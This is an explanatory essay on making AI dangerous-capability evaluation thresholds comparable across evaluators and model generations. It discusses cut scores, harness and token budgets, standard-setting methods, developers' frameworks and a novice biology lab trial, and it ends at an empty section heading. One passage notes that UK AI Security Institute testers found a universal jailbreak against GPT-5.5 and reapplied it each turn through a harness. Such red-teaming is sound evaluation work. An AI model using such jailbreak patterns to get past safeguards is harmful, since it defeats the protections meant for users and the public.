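# Keeping AI evaluation thresholds comparable across evaluators and model generations

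## What an evaluation threshold is and why it can shift

Developers of the most capable AI models test each new model for abilities that could do great damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. An evaluation threshold is the level of such an ability at which the developer must take a specified action, which may be adding safeguards, delaying the release or disclosing what it found. The evaluator, who runs the test and reports the result, may be the developer itself, a private firm or a government institute.

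In a hypothetical case, a developer decides that any model scoring 60% or more on its biology test needs extra safeguards before release. Two outside evaluators run the test on the same model, and one measures 55%, the other 64%. A year later the developer revises the test, and its next model scores 71%.

The nine-point gap between the two evaluators' scores could be due to chance. If the test has 200 tasks and each evaluator ran every task once, chance alone gives each score a standard error of up to about 3.5 points, and would produce a gap of nine or more points at most about one time in fifteen. More likely, the evaluators did something differently. One may have allowed the model more time, accepted partly correct answers, or tested a version that refuses weapons questions, which would lower its score even if the model could answer them. The 71% is harder to interpret. The new model may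 be more capable, the revised test may be easier, or old questions may have leaked into the new model's training data. Until somebody works out which score on the revised test corresponds to 60% on the original, nobody can tell whether 71% is above or below the threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take three points. It attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output). No safeguard depended on this score, but if one had been required at 60%, Anthropic's result would have triggered it and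 Epoch AI's would not.

### The words and the number

Developers usually state a threshold in words. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI then requires safeguards against misuse before any outside release and commits to publishing information about those safeguards. At the next level, "Critical", it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

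Evaluators can't test this directly by giving novices a model and seeing whether any of them build a weapon, so they use a cut score, which is the score on one version of one test that they take to mark the threshold. OpenAI calls its cut scores "indicative thresholds" and sets them in advance.

Licensing examiners have used the same distinction for decades. Michael Kane, writing in The Bar Examiner (2002), separates the performance standard, a description of the competence a candidate needs, from the passing score, a point on the scale. Both can be imprecise, but Kane thinks a vague standard does more harm. People can accept some uncertainty about the score if they are sure of the standard, but otherwise they have no basis for choosing a score. OpenAI's biology wording has this weakness. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that "High" could mean enabling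 0.01% of novices or all of them. Those two readings would put the passing score in very different places on any test.

A threshold's number can also change while its name stays the same. In June 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered the cutoff for "overweight" from a body mass index of 28 to 25 (for an adult of 5'6", from about 170 pounds to 155). According to The Bar Examiner, this reclassified 29 million Americans as overweight with no change in their weight. That change was visible to everyone. Drift is harder to see because the meaning of a score or threshold changes while its number or wording stays the same. For example, OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks refers to "reasonably hardened targets", and a network that counts as reasonably hardened today may seem poorly defended in three years. The fixed 2021 baseline in the biology wording gives some protection against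 drift, since the point of comparison doesn't change as everyday tools improve.

A cut score may not determine the verdict by itself. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders reads the scores alongside other evidence, may ask for deeper testing, and makes a recommendation to management. Two companies could therefore have identical scores and reach different verdicts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the stricter aim of defining in advance which results count as above each threshold. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so its wording may soon change.

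### What goes into a score

A test score looks like a property of the model. It is closer to a reading taken with a particular instrument, in a particular way, on a particular day. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes this out as

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\ p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the score and $\theta_{m,t}$ is the underlying ability of model $m$ at date $t$. The function $h$ depends on the test $b$ and its version $v$. The protocol $p$ covers most of what evaluators call the harness, the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, retries and the loop that keeps the model working. The budget $r$ limits what the model may use on a task, in attempts, time, money or tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes). The scoring method is $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation.

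Costa doesn't fit the equation to data, but the equation is useful as a checklist because any term that differs between two scores could explain the gap between them. How an evaluator should handle each term depends on the comparison.

| Factor | Two evaluators, one model | Two years, two models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Same version, with the same safeguards on or off | Differs, since this is the thing to compare |
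| Test version | Same tasks | Same tasks, or a correction for the change |
| Harness | Same | Same, plus a separate run with the best current one |
| Budget | Same | Same, plus a separate run with a larger one |
| Scoring method | Same rules and same judge | Same, or rescore the old answers the new way |
| Date | Close together | Check for leaked answers and changed software |

The same model can score differently on the same test depending on when it is tested. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that companies hosting open models for others did noticeably worse with a newly released model than with an established one. Launch bugs tend to get fixed over time, so an evaluator who tests in the first week may record a lower score because of them. The same piece reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on a programming test by up to 11%. Hardware also matters, though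 it has no separate symbol in the equation. Engineers at Anthropic found that a momentary spike in memory use can shut down a task that the model would otherwise have completed.

Repeating the test doesn't fix most of this. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, start from the classical model of human testing, in which a score is true ability plus random error, so errors cancel out over many answers. For AI models, they add terms for phrasing, settings and context, each of which can push scores in a consistent direction. If the evaluator who got 55% had set a tight budget, a hundred more runs would give 55% again, with a very small margin of error.

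A cut score is incomplete without a token budget, because a model may perform better when it can use more tokens. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) draws on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in which performance improved by up to 59% as the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never completes the attack at 100 million tokens might do so at a billion, so a cut score with no budget lets through models that a determined attacker could get more capability from by using more tokens.

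Chance can still affect results, and its effect is large on expensive tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed that attack in two of ten attempts, which Anterola and colleagues calculate is consistent with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts in an early report and six of ten in a later evaluation. The same calculation gives ranges of roughly 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that ten attempts on each occasion can't show whether anything changed.

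The harness and budget make up much of elicitation, the effort to get the best performance a model can give. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better method. The AI Security Institute also warns that an evaluator who tunes prompts on the test tasks will overstate what the model can do. Elicitation also explains the extra runs in the table's last column. Freezing the harness makes it easy to compare model generations (the frontier models of different periods). But attackers will use the best tools available at the time, so a score from a three-year-old harness will understate what they can get from a model.

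When the test itself has changed, the evaluator has to correct for it. Linking means estimating which score on one test corresponds to a given score on another, and it is called equating when the two tests are interchangeable. It requires either anchor tasks, which stay unchanged in both versions or are run by several evaluators, or a reference model, a frozen model that evaluators retest under the new conditions. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, uses such overlaps to place the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tasks on one scale. Other evaluators replace percentages with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

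In the invented case, the evaluator who measured 55% could run last year's model on the revised test with everything else unchanged. Suppose it now scores 68%. The revision has then made the test 13 points easier for a model of that ability, so the new model's 71%, measured the same way, would correspond to about 58% on the old scale, which is below the cut. This estimate is rough because it relies on one reference model, and the test may not have become easier by the same amount for models of other abilities.

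### Three things "comparable" can mean

People who ask for comparable thresholds may want agreement, continuity or validity. Agreement means that different evaluators reach the same verdict on the same model. Continuity means that the same capability gets the same verdict in different years. Validity means that the score still indicates the danger it was chosen to indicate.

Evaluators agree when they reach the same verdict, even if their scores differ. With a threshold of 60%, evaluators who measure 70% and 79% agree that the model is above it, while those who measure 59% and 61% disagree despite having almost identical scores. This can happen with any cut score. Kane observes that a passing score imposes a sharp distinction where none existed before, and that candidates one point apart on either side of it hardly differ.

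Continuity can fail even when every evaluator agrees. One cause is contamination, which occurs when test tasks or answers are in a model's training data or the model can access them during the test. All evaluators will then measure the same inflated score. Another cause is saturation, which occurs when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Anterola and colleagues rejected one well-known set of hacking exercises as a basis for a threshold because models already solved about 93% of the exercises.

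Validity can fail even when agreement and continuity hold. American police and fire departments used to set minimum heights and weights for recruits as a stand-in for strength. Any two examiners with a tape measure will agree on a recruit's height, and an inch is the same length in every decade. The Bar Examiner notes that courts still threw out many of these rules because nobody had shown that the measurements were related to job performance. Fire departments later moved to tests of abilities that firefighting requires, such as aerobic capacity.

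The steps that make an AI test comparable can also cause it to miss a growing threat. The simulated network attack starts every model from the same point of entry so that results can be compared. Real attackers have to get in first, by tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. If next year's models get much better at trickery and nothing else, every evaluator will report the same score as this year, even though the threat has grown. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. It asks evaluators who use a stand-in for a dangerous task to work with experts in the field to gather evidence that the stand-in is a good one. Evaluators still need that evidence when they have all standardized the harness.

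### What a wrong verdict costs

If the model in the invented case is actually over the threshold, a developer that trusts the 55% result will release a dangerous model without the safeguards it promised. OpenAI reserves its framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the model is harmless, a developer that trusts the 64% result will add safeguards nobody needed and make users wait. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and restricting a model that is good at finding security flaws also keeps it from the people who repair them.

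Missing a danger and restricting a model needlessly are unlikely to be equally harmful, and the difference affects how sure a developer should be before it acts. If a missed danger is twenty times as harmful as a needless restriction, restricting the model has the lower expected harm whenever the chance that it is over the threshold exceeds one in 21. The true ratio is unknown, but for harms of the size OpenAI describes, waiting until a crossing is more likely than not is hard to defend.

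On 7 August 2026, while it was still testing a model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It therefore paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded after further evaluations that the model did meet the threshold. The pause would have disrupted work for those 25 days even if the evaluations had found that Astra was below the threshold.

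An evaluator can build the same caution into the number by keeping a guard band, a margin between the cut score and the score it accepts as proof that a model is below the threshold. With a guard band of eight points under the 60% line, an evaluator would clear a model only if it scored below 52%. Scores of 55% and 64% are both too high, so the two evaluators who seemed to disagree would both tell the developer to add safeguards or test further. However, a guard band also holds up more harmless models.

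## Turning a described danger into a passing score

Somebody has to choose a cut score before an evaluator can put a guard band around it. The developer in the invented case chose 60%, and an outsider could reasonably ask why it didn't choose 50% or 75%. Boards that license doctors, lawyers and teachers have a panel of experts turn a description of competence into a number. The panel first has to agree on how to describe a borderline candidate, someone who only just meets the standard.

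For an AI threshold, the borderline candidate is a system just able to cause the described harm. The panel's description has to cover the system's harness and budget and the skills of the person using it. For attacks on critical infrastructure, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) sets an example threshold at a system whose code can spread through a network and do damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. The code would have to get past security products that meet the standard required of infrastructure operators and are in use now or will be next year. Experts can argue about whether 10% is the right figure. One reason to set it lower is that an attacker who could try ten times without the failures raising an alarm would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

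### The Angoff method

In 1971, William Angoff, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, described one of the most widely used procedures. Each judge estimates, for every task in the test, the probability that the borderline candidate would solve it. A judge who gives three tasks 90%, 60% and 30% expects the borderline candidate to solve 1.8 of them. The sum of a judge's estimates over the whole test is that judge's cut score, and the panel's cut score is the average across judges. Organisers often then show the judges how real candidates did on each task, let them discuss their differences and collect a second round of estimates.

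Suppose five judges do this for a 40-task biology test and get totals of 22, 24, 26, 27 and 31. The mean is 26, so the panel sets the cut at 26 tasks, or 65%. The totals have a standard deviation of 3.4 tasks, which gives the mean a standard error of

$$\frac{3.4}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 1.5 \text{ tasks}$$

On such a small panel, one judge can change a verdict. If the judge who said 31 had missed the meeting, the cut score would have been 24.75, and a model that solved 25 tasks would have needed safeguards.

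Five other experts from the same field might have answered 24, 28, 29, 30 and 34, which would put the cut at 29 tasks, or 72.5%. A model that solves 27 tasks would then be above one panel's threshold and below the other's. The difference between two such panels' cuts has a standard error of about 2.1 tasks, and estimating the spread of opinion from only five judges adds uncertainty. Given both, the cuts would differ by three or more tasks by chance a little under a quarter of the time. A 95% range for the second panel's cut is about 20 to 32 tasks, or 50% to 80%.

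Adding judges reduces the standard error slowly. With the same spread of opinion, it would take 12 judges to reduce it to about one task and 46 to reduce it to half a task. Discussion also brings the totals closer together, but some of that agreement comes from judges deferring to each other, so a standard error calculated afterwards is too small. A second panel that has no contact with the first is a better check.

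The method is harder to use for AI because the judges have less experience to draw on. Licensing examiners have usually taught or supervised people near the borderline. Possibly nobody has worked with a system that is only just able to help a novice build a weapon, and experts' sense of which tasks are hard comes from watching people. A model may solve a problem that would take a specialist days but fail at something a student finds easy. Organisers can correct for this by showing the judges how existing models did on each task, but the judges may then treat the newest model's score as normal and set the passing score just above it.

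A total score can also hide whether a model helps with every step an attacker needs. OpenAI tests its models on five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If the 40-task test had eight tasks for each stage, a model could reach 26 by solving every task in the first three stages, two in the fourth and none in the fifth. A model that solved five tasks in every stage would score 25 and fall below the cut, although it would be some help at every stage. When an attacker has to complete every stage, the judges should set a cut for each stage as well as for the total. With only eight tasks per stage, though, the stage scores would be noisy.

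### Ordering the tasks, or sorting the models

The Bookmark method, which dates from the 1990s, replaces the 40 estimates with one decision. The organiser orders the tasks from easiest to hardest, using results from real test takers. Each judge works through them in that order and places a bookmark at the last task that the borderline candidate would probably solve. "Probably" usually means two times in three. A model from item response theory then converts the bookmark into a level of ability and the ability into a score. In its simplest form,

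$$P(\text{solve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test taker's ability and $b$ is the difficulty of the task. A two-in-three chance of solving the bookmarked task requires an ability of $b + 0.69$, and an even chance requires only $b$.

The choice between those two definitions of "probably" can therefore move the cut even if no judge moves a bookmark. If all 40 tasks were about as hard as the bookmarked one, the cut would be about 27 tasks under the two-in-three rule and 20 under the even-chance rule. Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so the shift would be smaller. In principle, judges compensate by placing their bookmarks further along under the even-chance rule, but it's hard to picture the difference between a task someone solves half the time and one they solve two-thirds of the time.

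For AI systems, the order of the tasks is the weak point. A task may have been hard for last year's models only because they couldn't use a web browser, and it may be trivial for next year's. If the order doesn't hold for the borderline system, no single place for the bookmark makes sense. Evaluators can check the order before the panel meets by ranking the tasks separately for two unrelated families of models and comparing the rankings. Ordering the tasks by how long they take skilled people avoids relying on old models, but the same tasks may not be hard for models.

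In the contrasting-groups method, experts use evidence other than the test to sort real candidates into those who meet the standard and those who don't. The organiser then looks for the score that best separates the groups. Suppose experts judge that six models, scoring 31%, 38%, 44%, 47%, 52% and 58%, are below a danger threshold and that three others, scoring 55%, 67% and 78%, are above it. A cut at 54% catches all three dangerous models but also restricts one harmless one. A cut at 60% restricts no harmless models but misses a dangerous one. The choice between them depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, which a panel can't determine from the scores.

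Cybersecurity suits this method better than biology because experts can watch a model break into systems in a controlled setting. When OpenAI assessed Astra, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Automated tests were less informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, it gave no cut score for either test and said it had based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole.

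Astra could now serve as a known example of a model above the threshold. But it is the only model OpenAI has placed there, and one model is weak evidence of where the next dangerous model will score. A developer can't set a passing score from known examples until a few dangerous models exist, and it would like to have one sooner.

### The developers' thresholds compared

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine included capability thresholds, most of them stated only in words. The table shortens some of the main ones. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, although much of the framework goes back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company still used the framework to rate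 Astra in September 2026. Google DeepMind's wording is from version 3.0 of its framework. Anthropic's older policy, version 2.2, had levels called CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). Its newer levels, CB-1 and CB-2, separate known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones.

| Developer and level | Domain | Wording, shortened | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
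| OpenAI, High | Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | None | Automated tests with preset scores, then expert or laboratory studies if needed |
| OpenAI, Critical | Biology and chemistry | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel one without human help | None | As above |
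| OpenAI, High | Cyber | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | None | As above |
| OpenAI, Critical | Cyber | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | None | For Astra, automated tests and expert-led attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI self-improvement | Fully automates AI research | One sign is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Speed sustained for several months |
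| Anthropic, CB-1 | Chemistry and biology | Known weapons; CBRN-3 covered significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | None | For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trials with novices, automated tasks and a public biology test |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Chemistry and biology | Novel weapons; CBRN-4 covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | None | Tests and expert judgement |
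| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helps low- to medium-resourced actors enough to add expected harm at severe scale | None | Early-warning tests |
| Magic | General trigger | Good enough at programming to need full danger tests | 50% on LiveCodeBench | Public programming test |
| xAI | Misuse | Rarely answers restricted requests | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | Test of refusals |

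Magic and xAI rely more on benchmark numbers than most of the other companies, but neither number in the table marks a level of danger. Magic's 2024 policy used its programming score to decide when to start testing properly for dangerous capabilities. The figure in xAI's 2025 framework measures how often a model answers requests it should refuse. A model could become far better at biology without that figure changing, so the figure reflects xAI's safeguards and is almost no guide to what the model could do if somebody got past them.

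The companies' thresholds match most closely at the level of helping non-experts with known weapons. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CBRN-3 both describe someone with a basic technical background. Microsoft's High level, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, includes help for a "medium-skilled actor" and gives a STEM education as an example, so OpenAI's novice and Microsoft's medium-skilled actor may well be the same person. But OpenAI's wording covers creating a weapon, while Anthropic's and Microsoft's also cover deploying or delivering it. A model that could help someone make an agent but not spread it might be above OpenAI's threshold and below the other two.

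Magic's biological threshold resembles OpenAI's High threshold but is harder to reach. A model crosses it by enabling a non-expert to synthesize "a viable pandemic agent" or an expert to synthesize a novel biological threat. The second condition is closer to OpenAI's Critical level. A model that only helped novices make a known chemical weapon would cross OpenAI's High threshold but not Magic's.

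The levels above these are harder to match. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology by helping a single expert, whereas CBRN-4 was about state programmes with teams of experts. A model can also reach Critical by completing the whole process by itself with the right equipment, which the CBRN-4 wording doesn't mention. Google DeepMind defines its level by expected harm, which depends on how many people would try an attack and how many victims each attack would have. Two evaluators could therefore agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it had reached that level. They would need shared estimates of both numbers before they could compare that level with OpenAI's High level.

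Even within one company, the wording of a threshold may leave it unclear whether a model has reached it. A model can meet OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks by exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The expert-led attacks OpenAI described for Astra involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had further evidence, and there is another way to meet the level, but an outsider can't tell how many systems count as "many".

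Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same group of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on stating the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only what companies have published, so a company with careful unpublished rules would still score badly. That matters little here, since an outside evaluator can't apply unpublished rules either.

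OpenAI has proposed a more direct route to shared thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company suggested in late 2026 that developers use perplexity, alongside other tests, to set common capability benchmarks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better, and OpenAI called it its closest approximation of a model's IQ. To compare scores, developers would have to use the same text and correct for differences in how their models split it into tokens. Even then, the scores would be only loosely connected to any particular harm. Two models could have the same perplexity even if only one developer had removed dangerous biology from the training data.

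### Whether a high score means real danger

A panel can follow its procedure perfectly and still set a passing score on the wrong test. Evaluators can check for this by measuring the harm, or a safe stand-in for it, and comparing the result with the score. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without safety classifiers.

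For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling.

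The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did look better on more detailed measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

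These results are a reason for caution about question-and-answer tests. Leading models had already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet the trial found no clear increase in what novices could complete. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write such tests in technical language novices wouldn't use, and that novices may not notice when an answer is wrong. Models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents during the trial. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A panel setting a cut on a question-and-answer test should therefore picture a novice using the model's answers at a laboratory bench, and judge how many of them would work there.

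The trial can't show whether those models had reached OpenAI's High level, because OpenAI doesn't say how much help counts as "meaningful". If "meaningful" meant doubling a novice's chance of success, the result is consistent with the models being above or below the threshold. If it meant a tenfold increase, the trial is good evidence that they were below, at least for these tasks. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so the results are weak evidence of whether someone could complete a real project from start to finish.

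The models are also old. The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra just over a year later. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. They published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and a developer that releases several models a year can't wait that long for results on each one. Occasional trials are still useful for setting cut scores by contrasting groups. An evaluator who knows how much each of several models helped novices can check whether the models that helped more also scored higher on the automated test.

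Larger trials won't be enough to measure the small probabilities that matter for the worst harms. Suppose a developer will accept at most one additional successful attack in a century and expects ten serious attempts a year. Its model can then raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. Even if nobody in the AI group succeeded, a trial would need about 3,000 people in that group to rule out a success rate of 0.1%. For thresholds this low, evaluators have to measure earlier steps that succeed more often and rely on expert judgement for the rest.

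### The objection that every cut score is arbitrary

Gene Glass, an American education researcher, argued in 1978 that every method of setting a cut score depends on an arbitrary decision. An Angoff panel relies on each judge's picture of a borderline candidate, a Bookmark panel on the rule that "probably" means two times in three, and the contrasting-groups method on how experts sorted the candidates. On this view, the procedures produce a number that looks precise, which makes it harder to see that somebody simply chose it. The worked Angoff example partly supports Glass, since a second panel could plausibly have set the cut anywhere from 50% to 80%.

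James Popham, another education researcher, replied in the same year that "arbitrary" can describe either a whim or a considered judgement, and that only a whim is a reason to reject the result. A panel can document its judgement so that others see which assumptions produced the number. Another panel can repeat the exercise, and the spread between their results shows how much confidence the number deserves. Evaluators can also check the number against outcomes, as the laboratory trial did for the tests. Popham's reply gives people a reason to prefer a panel's 65% to a round number that someone simply picked, though it doesn't make 65% the true cut.

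Thresholds borrowed from other fields lack a justification specific to AI evaluation, even when they look scientific. Evaluators often use a scale from behavioural science to decide whether graders agree well enough, which labels agreement above 0.61 "substantial". *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that this scale "has no special authority in AI evaluation" because its creators developed it for human raters in other settings. The paper proposes a threshold of 0.80 on a related measure for any scoring that decides whether a company may release a model. That figure is also a judgement, but it has a stated purpose that critics can dispute.

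Hong and colleagues had to set their own passing scores for the laboratory trial. After the sessions had ended, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure because of limits on what they could supply to participants. They made this change before they knew which participants had used AI, which made it harder to pick a figure that would give a preferred result. They also reported both figures and the reason, so readers can judge whether the change was fair.

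Outsiders have less information when developers set cut scores for their models. OpenAI fixes its indicative thresholds before testing, which prevents it from moving a cut to suit a result. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests. A second panel could repeat the judgement only if OpenAI gave it the tasks, the description of the borderline system and each judge's estimates. Dangerous tasks can't be published, but a government institute could hold them and convene the panel in private.

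## Fixing the test conditions and the scoring rules

A cut score of 65% applies only to the harness, budget and grader that the panel had in mind when it chose the score. A model tested under other conditions has in effect taken a different test, so the evaluator needs to fix the conditions before the first run. The hardest decision is whether to give every model the same setup.

### One setup for all, or the best for each

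ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only any notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets long.

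| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost, rounded | Provider Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

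The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning effort set to none under the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort under the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper in every row, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the gap.

OpenAI had described the likely cause two months earlier, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has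 an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra suggest the same.

Developers now train models to work with features that an old harness lacks, so a shared harness can understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones. An evaluator who froze a harness in 2024 and never looked at another could wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

Building a harness around the model causes the opposite problem. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness. The model scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the 97.1% largely measures the builders' work. The Provider Adapter is a milder case because its features are general and OpenAI also uses them in its products, but its score still measures the model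 and the software together.

People who ignore the difference between harnesses end up comparing scores from different tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread after Astra's launch, and that the outlet had printed it too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the gain under the same conditions was 55 points, not 92.

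### When to report both

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) bases the choice of harness on the claim an evaluator wants to make. To claim that one system outperforms another, the evaluator runs a controlled comparison, keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and using either one harness for all the systems or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand. METR does this when measuring time horizons, and retested models when it changed its test software.

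Evaluators use strong elicitation to support a claim that a system can do something. They use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have, and explain why it fairly represents real use. If they tune a separate setup for each model, OpenAI recommends labelling any comparison as one between whole systems.

Safeguard tests need a setup modelled on how an attacker would work. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that gets past the safeguards on many requests. They built a harness that stored the pattern and reapplied it on every turn. A tester who typed one request at a time might have concluded that the safeguards were much stronger.

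The verdict on a danger threshold should be based on results from strong elicitation, because attackers won't limit themselves to the evaluator's standard harness. The controlled comparison shows how much of the change in score since the last model is due to the new model itself. An evaluator can save money by running the shared setup first. If the model scores above the cut, the verdict is settled, because a better setup can't lower the score. If it scores below, the evaluator should try the best setup before clearing it, unless the score is so low that no plausible setup could make up the difference. An eight-point guard band would not have covered the 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3.

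An evaluator should report both results whenever it clears a model, and whenever the best available harness has changed since the previous generation. Suppose last year's model scored 40% with the shared setup and 45% with its best one, and this year's model scores 52% and 66%. If the threshold is 60%, an evaluator using only the shared setup would clear the new model, even though it exceeds the threshold with its best setup. A reader who compares last year's 40% with this year's 66% would see a gain of 26 points, but 14 of those come from the change of setup. Publishing all four scores prevents both mistakes.

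Strong-elicitation results are a poor basis for ranking models even when the labels are clear. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that evaluators usually run such tests only a few times, so the variation between runs can be larger than the difference between models. Evaluators may also help the model past an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. This is reasonable when the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best, but it makes the result hard to compare with other evaluators' results unless the evaluator records each intervention.

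### How far ordinary choices can move a score

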